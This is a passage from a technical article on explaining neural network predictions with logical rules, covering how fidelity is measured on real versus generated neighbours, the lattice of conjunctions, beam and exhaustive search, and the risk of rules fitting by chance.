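| Amine | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
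| Choline | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Scop | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Toxic | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The reply seems right for six datasets, because the rules do much better on them than a constant guess. On DssTox, the rules are barely better than a constant guess at distance 5 and worse at distance 10.

The meaning of the ratios is somewhat unclear. Srinivasan and colleagues write that the classes become less skewed as the neighbourhood grows, but if the figures are ratios of positives to negatives, the classes become more skewed on all seven datasets. Their statement fits better if the figures are the share of positives, because then five of the seven move towards one half. In that case, always guessing the majority class for DssTox would score 0.79 at distance 5 and 0.87 at distance 10, so the rules would still do worse than that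 guess at distance 10.

Averages can also hide neighbourhoods that contain only one class. If half of the neighbourhoods were entirely positive and half entirely negative, the average would be balanced, yet a constant guess within each neighbourhood would always be right. Small neighbourhoods are quite likely to contain only one class. On the carcinogenesis data, three neighbours would all have the same prediction about 29% of the time even if their predictions were independent, and similar molecules probably agree more often than that.

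High fidelity is very easy to get when the network makes the same prediction for everything in the neighbourhood. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first train has only one neighbour, a train with a short car and a closed car, and the network calls both trains eastbound. "If F1", "if F2" and "if F1 and F2" all have a fidelity of 1. Nothing in the neighbourhood shows what would make the network call a train westbound.

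Srinivasan and colleagues also argue that their high scores are not trivial because a difference of one feature can mean the presence or absence of a whole chemical structure, so a difference of five can be "a very substantial change". That is possible, but two molecules that differ in only five out of thousands of features may instead be almost identical. Many of the features are overlapping pieces of the same descriptions, so adding a ring to a molecule would probably change dozens of them at once.

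It would be better to report the fidelity of a constant guess for each neighbourhood and average the difference between that and the explanation's fidelity. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2022), a later paper, does at least report a baseline. It uses a readable model to imitate another predictor. The two agreed 77% of the time on one dataset, compared with 53% for the baseline, and 85% on another, compared with 63%.

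The same paper tested the explanations on two artificial problems where the correct explanation was known. On a chess problem, the readable model matched every prediction, but the explanations passed the test only 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the baseline. Perfect agreement on predictions therefore didn't guarantee correct explanations.

The cases where an explanation and a network disagree may also be the most important. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear models to networks that predict numbers. Some of these linear models imitated their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over a simple model. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

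### Real and generated neighbours

Overfitting is a serious problem for DRMs because real neighbours are scarce. LIME generates its neighbours, so it can use thousands to fit an explanation and thousands of new ones to test it.

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to avoid impossible molecules. They also consider it important in biology to base every explanation on data that the network saw in training. Real neighbours are always possible inputs, with combinations of features that actually occur.

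In Burger's experiments, generating new records by adding random noise to census records produced impossible values 73% of the time. The records had five numerical columns, including capital gains and capital losses, neither of which can be negative. Most people have zero for both, and noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better. Drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values.

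These failures depend heavily on the data. With a different set of columns, which left out capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the neighbours from LIME's own generator were physically impossible. But a test for unusual records flagged 36% of these neighbours, compared with 10% of real records that Burger had set aside. On real people similar to the one being explained, the average squared disagreement between the explanation and the model was 0.017 for explanations fitted to LIME's neighbours and 0.006 for those fitted to resampled real records.

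Unrealistic combinations of values may not cause this difference. When Burger shuffled each column of the resampled records separately, which breaks up the combinations, the disagreement hardly changed. LIME's generator also spreads its neighbours more widely, which could matter more.

Generated neighbours tend to be far from the explained input because there are more possible rows far from it than close to it. Of the rows that differ from the chemist's molecule in one to five of its 2,196 features, 99.8% differ in exactly five. If a program picked neighbours from these rows with equal probability, she would learn almost nothing from the fidelity about molecules that differ in just one or two features.

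Burger measured this effect with a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He fitted a simple model around each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary. Only 4.3% of the generated neighbours fell in the innermost region, where the skill was 0.26, compared with 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) had already found the same pattern for LIME on data of this shape, with fidelity clearly worse near the explained point than farther away. LIME gives nearby neighbours more weight, which reduces the problem but evidently doesn't remove it. The DRM measure gives every neighbour the same weight up to the cut-off, so a molecule at distance 5 counts as much as one at distance 1.

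Real neighbours cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. A generated neighbour can have one feature without the other, so the network's output on it can show their separate effects, provided that the network behaves sensibly on such an input. This is far from certain, and a dishonest developer can even build a network that detects generated inputs and behaves well only on those.

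A sensible compromise might be to generate neighbours for the search and use real ones for the score. Li and colleagues propose a measure similar to this. The usual measure tests an input's explanation on generated points nearby, whereas theirs tests how well the explanations of nearby points predict the network's answer for a real input. Every test is then on a realistic input, even if the explanations come from generated ones. They argue that this suits people who want to know how a model works on the task it was trained for, because networks can behave erratically outside their training data and the usual measure gives higher scores to explanations that fit that behaviour.

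## Searching the lattice of conjunctions with a beam

Fidelity lets a program compare any two rules, but the program still has to find good ones. The chemist's molecule has 397 active features, and a rule can include or omit each one, which gives about 3 × 10^119 possible rules. Limiting rules to five conditions still leaves about 81 billion. A *beam search* scores only a few thousand of these, because it builds rules one condition at a time and keeps only the few best at each length.

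### The explanation lattice

An input with three active features, A, B and C, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of conditions: the empty set, A, B, C, "A and B", "A and C", "B and C", and all three. An input with *k* active features has 2^*k* such sets. The *explanation lattice* consists of all these sets, ordered by inclusion, so "A" lies between the empty set and "A and B".

The rules range from the empty rule, which has no conditions and so covers every input, to the most specific rule, which requires every active feature. Each step between them adds or removes one condition. The order is a lattice because any two rules have a closest common generalization and a closest common specialization. For "A and B" and "B and C", these are "B", the condition they share, and "A, B and C", which combines them.

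Srinivasan and colleagues define a logical explanation as a set of rules that, given the background knowledge, implies the input's class. Every rule in the lattice passes this test. The first train has a short car, so the rule "if a train has a short car, it is eastbound" implies that the train is eastbound. Rules about closed cars or long cars imply it too. The definition doesn't involve the network, since "if a train has a short car, it is westbound" would explain the opposite answer equally well. In their preprint, they accept that logical implication is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. A program needs a score such as fidelity to choose between the candidates.

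### General and specific rules

Inductive logic programming ordered rules this way long before anyone used them to explain networks. According to the survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), one set of rules is more general than another if everything that follows from the second also follows from the first. No algorithm can check this in every case, so most systems check subsumption instead, which is also the test used to remove repeated features from a DRM. Checking subsumption can be slow when rules contain many variables.

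The explanation lattice is an easy special case. Its rules all have the same "then" part and treat each feature as a single unit, so one rule subsumes another exactly when its conditions are a subset of the other's. But the lattice ignores logical relations between features. If a train has a long closed car, both F3 ("has a long car") and F4 ("has a car that is long and closed") are active. The rules "F4" and "F3 and F4" hold for exactly the same trains, but the lattice lists them separately, so a search may waste time on both.

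The *least general generalisation* of two rules is the most specific rule that is more general than both. *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses* reports that Plotkin proved every finite set of clauses has one under subsumption. In the explanation lattice, it consists of the conditions that the rules share. The first train has F1, F2 and F3, and its neighbour has only F1 and F2, so Srinivasan and colleagues get "if F1 and F2, then eastbound".

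This leads to a quick test for whether a perfect rule exists. The test starts with all the active features and removes any that is missing from a neighbour with the explained prediction. In the example with 12 neighbours, p6 lacks A, so "B and C" remains. None of n1 to n6 satisfies this rule, so its fidelity is 1. A perfect rule must hold for all of p1 to p6, so it can use only B and C. If one of n1 to n6 had both features, it would satisfy every such rule, and no conjunction would be perfect.

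Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes the same procedure, called Find-S, as a way to learn conjunctions from correctly labelled examples. It needs only one pass through the data, but it is a poor way to produce explanations. With only three neighbours, the chemist's rule would keep at least 382 conditions. *Inductive logic programming at 30* notes that methods that start from examples and generalise typically produce unnecessarily long results. Find-S also doesn't help to choose between rules when no perfect one exists.

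### The difficulty of finding the best rule

Angluin and Laird proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method that worked in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Diochnos sets out the proof, which uses the *vertex cover* problem. Given some points joined by lines, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end.

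The proof turns each of the *n* points into an active feature and creates two sorts of neighbours:

- for each point, one neighbour that lacks only that feature and has the explained prediction;
- for each line, *n* + 1 identical neighbours that lack the two features at its ends and have a different prediction.

Each condition in a rule then adds one error, because it wrongly excludes the neighbour that lacks that feature. Each line without a chosen point adds *n* + 1 errors, more than including every feature would add. The best rule therefore consists of the points in a smallest vertex cover, so a program that could always find the best rule quickly could also solve vertex cover quickly. All these neighbours are within distance 2 of the explained input, so using only close neighbours doesn't remove the difficulty.

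Approximation doesn't help in the worst case either. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that even when some conjunction fits nearly all the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that fits noticeably more than half. The problem remains NP-hard if the program may return a threshold on a weighted sum instead. Getting half right is trivial, because one of the two constant answers always achieves that. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) states a similar result for conjunctions without "not", the kind the DRM search uses.

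The rule with the highest fidelity is much easier to find in a small neighbourhood than in the worst case. Any rule can be replaced by the conditions that the explained input shares with all the neighbours that satisfy the rule and have the explained prediction. The new rule has at least the same fidelity, because it still covers those neighbours and covers none that the original rule didn't. A program can therefore find the highest possible fidelity by trying every subset of the neighbours that have the explained prediction. With three neighbours there are at most 8 subsets, and with 19, the average for DssTox at distance 5, there are at most 524,288. With 83, the average at distance 10, there could be about 10^25, which is too many to try. The rules found this way could again have hundreds of conditions, so finding a short rule requires searching for short rules directly.

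### Poor rules with excellent extensions

Adding a condition can only reduce a rule's coverage or leave it unchanged, because every input that satisfies "A and C" also satisfies "A". Fidelity can go either way. If the new condition excludes a neighbour with a different prediction, it corrects an error, and if it excludes one with the explained prediction, it creates an error. These are the scores for the whole lattice in the example with 12 neighbours:

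| Number of conditions | Rules and their fidelity in twelfths |
|---|---|
| 0 | empty rule 6 |
| 1 | A 10, B 9, C 9 |
| 2 | A and B 10, A and C 11, B and C 12 |
| 3 | A, B and C 11 |

Adding C to B excludes n1, n2 and n3, which raises the score from 9 to 12. Adding A as well excludes p6, which lowers the score to 11. The best rule combines B and C, the two worst single conditions, and omits A, the best one.

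A program therefore can't safely discard a rule just because its score is low. *Inductive logic programming at 30* describes a safe kind of pruning for searches that require a rule to cover every positive example. If a rule misses one, every extension of it will too, so the program can drop them all. In the example, this would eliminate A because p6 lacks it. But a search for high fidelity accepts some errors, so a rule that misses one neighbour may still be the best available.

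Fidelity has a safe test too. At best, an extension of a rule keeps every neighbour the rule covers that has the explained prediction, and excludes every neighbour with a different prediction. Rule A covers five neighbours with the explained prediction, and six neighbours have a different one, so no extension of A can score more than 11. For B and C the limit is 12. Once a program has found a rule that scores 12, it can drop A and everything built from it. An ordinary beam search doesn't calculate these limits and drops rules according to their current scores, which is quick but can lose the best rule.

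### The procedure

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) specifies a beam search in full. It uses a different score, but the procedure works equally well with fidelity. The *beam width*, *B*, is the number of rules the program keeps at each step (unrelated to feature B in the example).

1. Start with the empty rule and record it as the best so far.
2. Extend each kept rule in every possible way by adding one active feature that it doesn't yet contain.
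3. Remove duplicates, since adding B to A gives the same rule as adding A to B.
4. Score the new rules.
5. If the top one beats the best so far, record it instead.
6. Keep the *B* highest-scoring new rules and discard the rest, using some fixed method to break ties.
7. Go back to step 2, unless the rules have reached the maximum length.

In pseudocode, with *L* as the maximum length:

```
best = empty rule
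beam = { empty rule }
repeat L times:
    candidates = { }
    for each rule R in beam:
        for each active feature f not in R:
            add "R and f" to candidates, unless already there
    score every rule in candidates
    if the top candidate scores higher than best:
        best = top candidate
    beam = the B highest-scoring candidates
return best
```

The program has to record the best rule separately because scores can fall as rules get longer. Otherwise, in the example, it would end with "A, B and C", which scores 11, even if it had found a better rule earlier.

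For the chemist's molecule, with *B* = 5 and *L* = 5, the program scores the empty rule, 397 single conditions and at most 5 × (396 + 395 + 394 + 393) = 7,890 longer rules. The total is fewer than 8,300 rules out of 81 billion.

A search that stops as soon as a step brings no improvement can miss a better rule. Suppose one neighbour with the explained prediction lacks both D and E, a neighbour with a different prediction lacks only D, and another lacks only E. Adding either D or E to the empty rule corrects one error and creates another, so the score stays the same. Adding both corrects two errors and creates only one. *Inductive logic programming at 30* describes the same weakness in TILDE, a program that learns decision trees in logic. TILDE can get stuck when it needs several conditions but the first ones bring no improvement on their own. The usual remedy is *lookahead*, which adds several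 conditions at once but requires more computation. Wang and colleagues avoid stopping too early by always continuing to a fixed length.

The order of conditions does not matter in a conjunction, so a search can reach "B and C" from either B or C, which gives it some protection against a bad early choice. The protection disappears when formulas mix "and" with "or". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) compares beam search with an exact method for describing what a single neuron responds to. In one case, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the best formula was "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". Once the search had joined "ball pit" and "flower", it could apply "not dining room" only to both. The paper attributes the error to beam search's inability to backtrack.

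### What the DRM experiments leave open

Srinivasan and colleagues describe their beam search in only two sentences. They equate its width of 5 with the number of rules it returns, although a beam search can keep a different number of rules at each step than it returns at the end.

They don't mention where the search starts, whether it adds or removes conditions, how it breaks ties or when it stops. Their formal algorithm doesn't specify these details because it only defines the desired result, a rule with the highest fidelity in the lattice. A beam search can't guarantee such a result, and a footnote in the article allows for a "near-optimal" solution. Aleph, an ILP system by Srinivasan, doesn't fill in the details either, because they used it to construct the features but used none of its search procedures.

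The rules had one to four conditions on average, which suggests that the search started from the empty rule, since it would otherwise have had to remove hundreds of conditions. It is also unclear whether the empty rule could be an answer, because the article excludes it from its definition of an explanation but not from its definition of the best one. This matters when the network gives every neighbour the same prediction, because the empty rule then has perfect fidelity and "everything near this molecule is carcinogenic" may be the least misleading explanation available.

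Anyone who repeated the experiment would have to fill these gaps, and could get different rules from the same network and the same neighbours.

### A search worked through

In the example with 12 neighbours, a search of width 1 goes as follows:

1. The empty rule scores 6.
2. The single conditions score 10 for A, 9 for B and 9 for C. The program keeps A.
3. The extensions of A score 10 for "A and B" and 11 for "A and C". The program keeps "A and C".
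4. The only remaining extension, "A, B and C", also scores 11, which is no improvement.

The search returns "A and C", which has a fidelity of 11/12. It scored seven of the eight rules in the lattice but did not score the best one.

With width 2, the program keeps A and one of the other two conditions after the first round. B and C are tied, so suppose it keeps B. Extending A gives "A and B" and "A and C", and extending B gives "A and B" again and "B and C". The program removes the duplicate and scores the three rules at 10, 11 and 12. It records "B and C", which "A, B and C" doesn't beat in the last round, so the search returns "B and C" with a fidelity of 12/12.

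The tie is harmless here because keeping C instead of B would have led to the same result. The choice would matter if a fourth feature, D, also scored 9 on its own but had no good extensions. A search of width 2 that broke the tie in favour of D would discard both B and C and never reach "B and C".

A beam of width 2 covers the entire lattice in this example, so it saves no work over trying everything. Beam search saves work only when there are more features, and then a wider beam no longer guarantees the best rule.

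### Starting from the most specific rule

A search can also start at the other end of the lattice and remove conditions. In the example, "A, B and C" scores 11. Removing one condition gives "A and B" at 10, "A and C" at 11 and "B and C" at 12. Even with a beam width of 1, the program finds the perfect rule after scoring only four rules.

This success depends on p6 lacking just one active feature. A neighbour that lacks five of them fails the rule until the program has removed all five conditions, and the first four removals don't improve the score. Starting from the empty rule avoids this delay, because each added condition immediately excludes every neighbour that fails it. It also takes much less computation when the aim is a short rule. For the chemist's molecule, a search of width 1 scores about 2,000 rules to reach five conditions from the empty rule, but about 79,000 to reach five from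 the full set of 397.

Progol, an influential ILP system, picks an example and builds the most specific rule that covers it, then searches from the empty rule towards that specific rule, as *Inductive logic programming at 30* explains. The DRM lattice has the same structure, with the conjunction of all active features as the most specific rule.

Starting at the specific end is more natural for images, because the network can classify the whole picture but may give a meaningless answer for an empty one. *FocaLogic* (Zhao, Chen and Xu, 2026) divides a picture into regions and removes one at a time. It keeps every reduced picture that leaves the network's answer unchanged, and repeats until no further removal is possible. From the results it builds a formula such as "region 1 and (region 4 or (regions 2 and 3 and (region 5 or region 6)))".

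Zhao and colleagues state that no smaller set of regions would preserve the prediction, but their procedure doesn't establish this. It discards a set as soon as the network's answer changes, although removing one more region, such as one containing an object that suggests another class, might change the answer back. Beam search over rules can make the same mistake when it discards a poor rule that further conditions would make excellent.

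### The cost of scoring a rule

The computation a search needs depends on both the number of rules and the work of scoring each one, which can range from almost none to a great deal. In the DRM experiments, scoring a rule takes almost no computation because the neighbours are fixed before the search begins. The program runs the network once on each neighbour and stores the predictions, which it can then use to score any number of rules without running the network again.

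It can do this very efficiently with rows of ones and zeros. In the example, each feature has a row that marks which of the neighbours p1 to p6 and n1 to n6 have it:

```
                      p1-p6    n1-n6
A                     111110   100000
B                     111111   111000
C                     111111   000111
B and C               111111   000000
explained prediction  111111   000000
```

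To combine B and C, the program writes a one wherever both rows have a one. It then compares the result with the row of predictions and counts 12 matches out of 12. Extending a rule takes one more operation of this kind, however many conditions it already has.

Scoring takes more computation when each rule needs new predictions. In FocaLogic, every reduced picture is a new input, so the network must run again for each candidate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of candidates can grow exponentially. They use fewer, larger regions and offer a form of beam search that creates at most a fixed number of new candidates from each existing one. This is a weaker limit than an ordinary beam width. With a limit of three, there may be 3 candidates after one step, 9 after two and 27 after three, apart from duplicates, whereas an ordinary beam of width 3 never keeps more than 3.

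Wang and colleagues score a rule by the model's average output when the features in the rule keep their values and the others vary as they do in the data. The program has to calculate this average separately for each rule. With *n* features, *B* rules kept in the beam and a maximum rule length of *L*, the search needs at most about *n* × *L* × *B* calculations. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, a beam width of 5 and a maximum of 30 pixels per rule, that is at most about 118,000. The search took 347 seconds on average with 16 parallel threads.

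Each calculation was fairly quick because Wang and colleagues explained sets of decision trees and paired them with a model of the data that lets a program compute the average directly. With a neural network, a program would usually have to estimate the average from a sample of inputs. At 100 inputs per rule, 118,000 calculations would require nearly 12 million predictions.

A compromise is to generate a large set of neighbours once, store the network's predictions for them and reuse both for every rule. This works well for fidelity, which is calculated from all the neighbours, but less well for precision, which is calculated only from those that satisfy the rule. If each feature keeps its value with probability 1/2, only about 31 of 1,000 neighbours satisfy a rule with five conditions. Searches for anchors instead generate new inputs for each rule, so that all of them satisfy it.

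With stored predictions, the program can try thousands of rules with little computation, but it has no more evidence for choosing between them. With three neighbours, fidelity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so most of the 8,300 rules in a search for the chemist would tie with many others. How the program breaks ties, which Srinivasan and colleagues don't describe, could then largely determine which five rules it keeps.

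## What a wider beam gains and costs

In the example with 12 neighbours, widening the beam from 1 to 2 was enough to find the perfect rule, "B and C". A wider beam keeps more of the rules that score poorly at first but may become excellent when extended. It also takes more computation, and when there are few neighbours it can make the explanation worse, because a search that tries more rules is more likely to find one that fits by chance.

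### The number of rules scored

If an input has *k* active features, the search begins by scoring *k* single conditions. A rule with *j* conditions can take on any of the *k* − *j* remaining features, so extending *B* kept rules gives at most *B* × (*k* − *j*) new ones. Up to a maximum length of *L*, the search scores at most

k + B × [(k − 1) + (k − 2) + … + (k − L + 1)]

rules, not counting the empty one. As long as the rules are short, this is about *B* × *k* for each added condition, so doubling the width roughly doubles the work. These are the numbers for the chemist's molecule, with 397 active features and rules of up to five conditions:

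| Search | Rules scored, at most | Share of all such rules |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 1,975 | 1 in 41 million |
| Width 5 | 8,287 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Width 50 | 79,297 | 1 in 1 million |
| Exhaustive | 8.1 × 10^10 | all |

Duplicates hardly change these figures. Two different rules of the same length share at most one extension, so five kept rules produce at most ten duplicates per step.

Even a beam of width 50 explores only a tiny part of the lattice, and there may be better ways to use the same computation. Scoring every rule with one or two conditions takes 79,003 evaluations, slightly fewer than the beam of width 50, and always finds the best of those rules. In the DRM experiments at distance 5, the rules averaged no more than two conditions on six of the seven datasets.

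Trying all 81 billion rules may also be feasible. Once the program has stored the network's predictions, scoring a rule takes only a few machine operations. At 100 million rules a second, the whole search would take about 14 minutes.

Exhaustive search would be much quicker in a small neighbourhood. With three neighbours at distance 5 or less, at most 15 of the chemist's features can distinguish them, and adding any other feature to a rule never changes its fidelity. Those 15 features give 4,943 rules of up to five conditions, fewer than a beam of width 5 scores when searching all 397 features. Even with 19 neighbours, the largest average at that distance, at most 95 features matter, and they give about 61 million rules. A program could score those in under a second, so beam search isn't really needed in neighbourhoods of this size.

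Width matters more when each candidate requires a new run of the network, as in the image method of Vasu and colleagues, which blurs everything outside a chosen set of objects. They prove that their search finds every minimal sufficient set if the beam is wide enough and the network's score never falls when another object becomes visible. A picture with 10 labelled objects has 1,023 non-empty sets to try, and one with 20 has over a million. They used a beam of width 3 with up to five extensions per kept set, so each step required at most 15 new pictures. This takes very little computation, but the proof doesn't apply to such a narrow beam. The score condition doesn't always hold either, since hiding an object sometimes raised the score in their experiments.

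### How often beam search misses the best answer

Srinivasan and colleagues report results only for a beam width of 5, and Vasu and colleagues only for a width of 3, so it is unclear how much fidelity either search lost by keeping so few candidates. The available evidence on the effect of width comes from related searches.

The best evidence on beam width is in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, which compares beam search with an exact method, though for describing neurons rather than explaining predictions. A description's score is the image area where the description holds and the neuron is most active, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. A perfect match scores 1.

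The comparison covered three image classifiers that recognise scenes. Descriptions could combine up to three of 1,198 concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". The beam width was 5. The table shows how often beam search returned a different description from the exact method. The scores are averages over the neurons for which the two descriptions differed.

| Network | Different description | Different concepts | Beam search score | Best score |
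|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 21% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search did fairly well. It scored about 54,000 of some 15 billion possible descriptions, yet it matched the exact method for 61% to 91% of neurons. When it returned a different description, the average score was only about 5% or 6% lower. But in most of these cases the two descriptions named different concepts, so a user would have gotten a different idea of what the neuron does.

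The percentages for rules that explain predictions are hard to estimate. Some of the differences in the table could not occur in such rules, because a pure conjunction can't connect the right concepts in the wrong way, so the column for different concepts is more relevant. However, these cases often involved "and" or "and not", which suggests that conjunctions are the harder part of the search.

Two descriptions rarely tie on overlap, because it is calculated from a huge number of pixels. But fidelity on 12 neighbours has only 13 possible values, so many rules may share the top score, and a narrow beam then has a better chance of finding one of them.

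The length of a description may matter more than the width of the beam. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced this kind of search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, with a beam of width 10. When they raised the maximum length from one concept to ten, the average score for a ResNet rose 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099. That is far more than the exact method gained over beam search at three concepts, although the averages cover different sets of neurons. However, a description with ten concepts is much harder to read.

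In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue for a wider beam when searching for anchors, which are rules built for high precision. They say a greedy search, which keeps one rule at a time, can never undo a bad choice and returns the shortest anchor it finds even if another has higher coverage. They therefore use a beam of width 10 in all their experiments, and expect it to find anchors with higher coverage. This is plausible, but they give no results for the greedy search and leave the effect of the width to future work.

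Many users may be running the greedy version. Alibi, a software library with its own anchor search, uses a beam width of 1 by default, according to the documentation page for Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*, which describes this setting as greedy. A user who compares Alibi's anchors with published results should check the width first.

### Rules that fit by luck

A high score can be misleading because it comes from a small sample of neighbours. The more rules a program tries, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by chance. In work on rule learning, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) named this problem over-searching (*Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*). It comes from the number of rules tried, so it can happen even when every rule has just one condition, whereas the more familiar kind of overfitting comes from a model that is too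 complex for its data.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose a rule has nothing to do with the network's behaviour and agrees with it on each neighbour with probability 1/2. With *m* neighbours, it has perfect fidelity with probability 1/2^*m*. If a search tries *N* such rules, it can expect *N*/2^*m* of them to be perfect by chance. For the chemist's molecule, the expected numbers are:

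| Neighbours | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 50 | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 247 | 1,036 | 9,912 | 10 billion |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 | 19 | 20 million |
| 27 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0.0006 | 605 |

On the carcinogenicity data, the average number of neighbours is three at distance 5 and 27 at distance 10. With three neighbours, a perfect score is almost meaningless at any beam width. With 12, the width matters a great deal. If the rules are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck is 38% at width 1 and 87% at width 5. With 27 neighbours, any reasonable beam width is safe, but an exhaustive search is not.

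The real numbers will be different because the rules are not independent. Rules that share conditions tend to be right or wrong together, so there are effectively fewer of them. Beam search pushes the numbers the other way because it extends rules that already score well, including those that do so by luck. The table is therefore a guide to when to worry, not an estimate of how many bad rules a search returns.

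Ties make the problem worse. Suppose the network gives all three of the chemist's neighbours the same prediction as her molecule. Any rule built from the 382 features that they all share then has a fidelity of 1. There are about 67 billion such rules with up to five conditions, or 82% of all the rules she could be shown. A wider beam would only give her more of these rules, which could give different predictions for almost any other molecule.

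Some evidence from elsewhere in rule learning suggests that a more thorough search can lower predictive accuracy. In *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, Webb (1996) compared a system that learns and uses every possible rule with the usual approach, which builds a set of rules by simple hill-climbing. The hill-climbing approach predicted more accurately. But the study compared whole sets of rules used for prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of beam width in a search for one rule.

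### Holding back some neighbours

The most direct remedy is to search on some of the neighbours and score the result on the others. The search then finds more lucky rules, because it has less data. If it uses 6 of 12 neighbours, the expected number of lucky rules at width 5 rises from 2 to 129. But a rule unrelated to the network will be right on only about half of the held-back neighbours, whatever it scored in the search, so scoring on them exposes the lucky rules.

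For a single input, the held-back score is too imprecise to show whether a wider beam improved the rule by two or three percentage points. If the true fidelity is 0.83 and there are 26 test neighbours (about half the average for Choline at distance 10), the standard error is about 0.07. Averaging over 200 inputs would reduce it to about 0.005 if the errors were independent, which is small enough to compare widths.

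When there are too few neighbours to split, a program can search on all but one, check the rule on the one left out, and repeat this for each neighbour. Three neighbours take three searches and give three test results. These are weak evidence about one molecule, but an average over a whole dataset would show whether the 0.99 reported for carcinogenicity also applies to neighbours that the search has not used. The extra computation is minor, since each search only looks up stored predictions.

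### Penalising long rules

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for each condition. This makes the search less likely to add a condition that gets only one more neighbour right. How large the penalty should be depends on how many features the search can choose from.

Suppose a good rule agrees with the network on each neighbour with probability 0.9. Correcting one error then makes the data 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely under the rule. A common penalty halves a rule's prior probability (its plausibility before seeing the data) for each added condition. One corrected neighbour then justifies three extra conditions, because 9 is more than 2 × 2 × 2. This is far too lenient when there are 397 features to try. If all of them are equally plausible, picking a particular one should divide the prior probability by 397. A condition then has to correct at least three errors, since 9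 × 9 = 81 is less than 397 and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 is more.

With three neighbours, a condition could hardly ever pass this test, so the search would nearly always return the empty rule. That is a fair result, because three neighbours provide so little evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues have a different objection to halving the probability for each condition. They doubt that a formula based on length captures what an expert considers relevant, and they use an expert's ranking instead.

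A length penalty can't separate rules of equal length, though. If 382 single conditions all fit perfectly, they all receive the same penalty.

### Keeping the beam varied

A beam of width 5 may contain far fewer than five real alternatives. Many DRM features are overlapping pieces of the same descriptions, so the five best rules could easily cover exactly the same neighbours. Adding the same feature to each rule would then give the same score, and keeping all five would be no better than keeping one.

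A program can avoid this by keeping only one rule for each set of covered neighbours. This loses no fidelity, because if two rules of the same length cover the same neighbours, they will still do so after the program adds the same conditions to both. The kept rule can therefore lead to any score that the discarded one could have.

Removing copies also limits how wide the beam needs to be. Three neighbours have only 2^3 = 8 subsets, so a beam of width 8 without copies can't miss the highest fidelity for the allowed length. For 12 neighbours, a width of 4,096 is enough, and the search would score at most 6.5 million rules. With 27 neighbours there are 134 million subsets, so a beam that wide is impractical, but removing copies would still make better use of a narrow beam.

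The discarded rules can mean different things to a chemist even if they cover the same neighbours. The program should therefore store them and show them at the end, so that someone can choose among the rules that fit equally well.

### Exact search with optimistic limits

*Branch and bound* finds the best rule without scoring every rule. It discards any rule whose optimistic limit, the highest score its extensions could reach, is below the best score found so far. For fidelity, a program can tighten this limit slightly by counting as errors all neighbours that have every active feature but a different prediction, since no rule can exclude them.

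The exact method for describing neurons keeps a list of unfinished descriptions and always extends the one with the highest upper bound on its score. To save time, it first calculates rough bounds from totals over all the images, then calculates tighter ones image by image only for descriptions that reach the top of the list. For each ResNet neuron, it estimated bounds for about 128 million descriptions on average but calculated the exact score of only 47. This took 5,768 seconds, slightly less than the 5,929 seconds for an ordinary beam search of width 5.

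Estimated scores can also speed up beam search. A version that used them to decide which candidates to score exactly took 123 seconds and found the same descriptions as the ordinary beam search. They also make a wider beam much faster. In a simpler test, with 847 concepts that never overlapped, widening the beam from 5 to 20 raised the time per neuron from 0.17 to only 0.20 minutes. With an earlier method of estimating scores, the time rose from 0.62 to 2.84 minutes.

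The limits help less when no description fits well, because many candidates look about equally promising and the list becomes very long. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* suggests switching to beam search in such cases. The same problem could arise with fidelity. Every rule that covers all the neighbours with the explained prediction has a limit close to 1, so the program can discard few rules until it finds a nearly perfect one.

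Exact search is effectively the widest possible beam, so it never misses the highest-scoring rule, even when that rule scores highest only by chance. Its users therefore have even more reason to hold back some neighbours to test the rule on.

### Choosing a width

A user can find out whether a wider beam helps for a particular network with a fairly small experiment. If the neighbourhoods are small enough for an exact search, there is no width to choose, and it is more useful to check the rules on neighbours left out of the search. Otherwise, the user can take a few hundred inputs, split each neighbourhood once, and run the search at several widths, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The split and the tie-breaking method should stay the same so that only the width changes.

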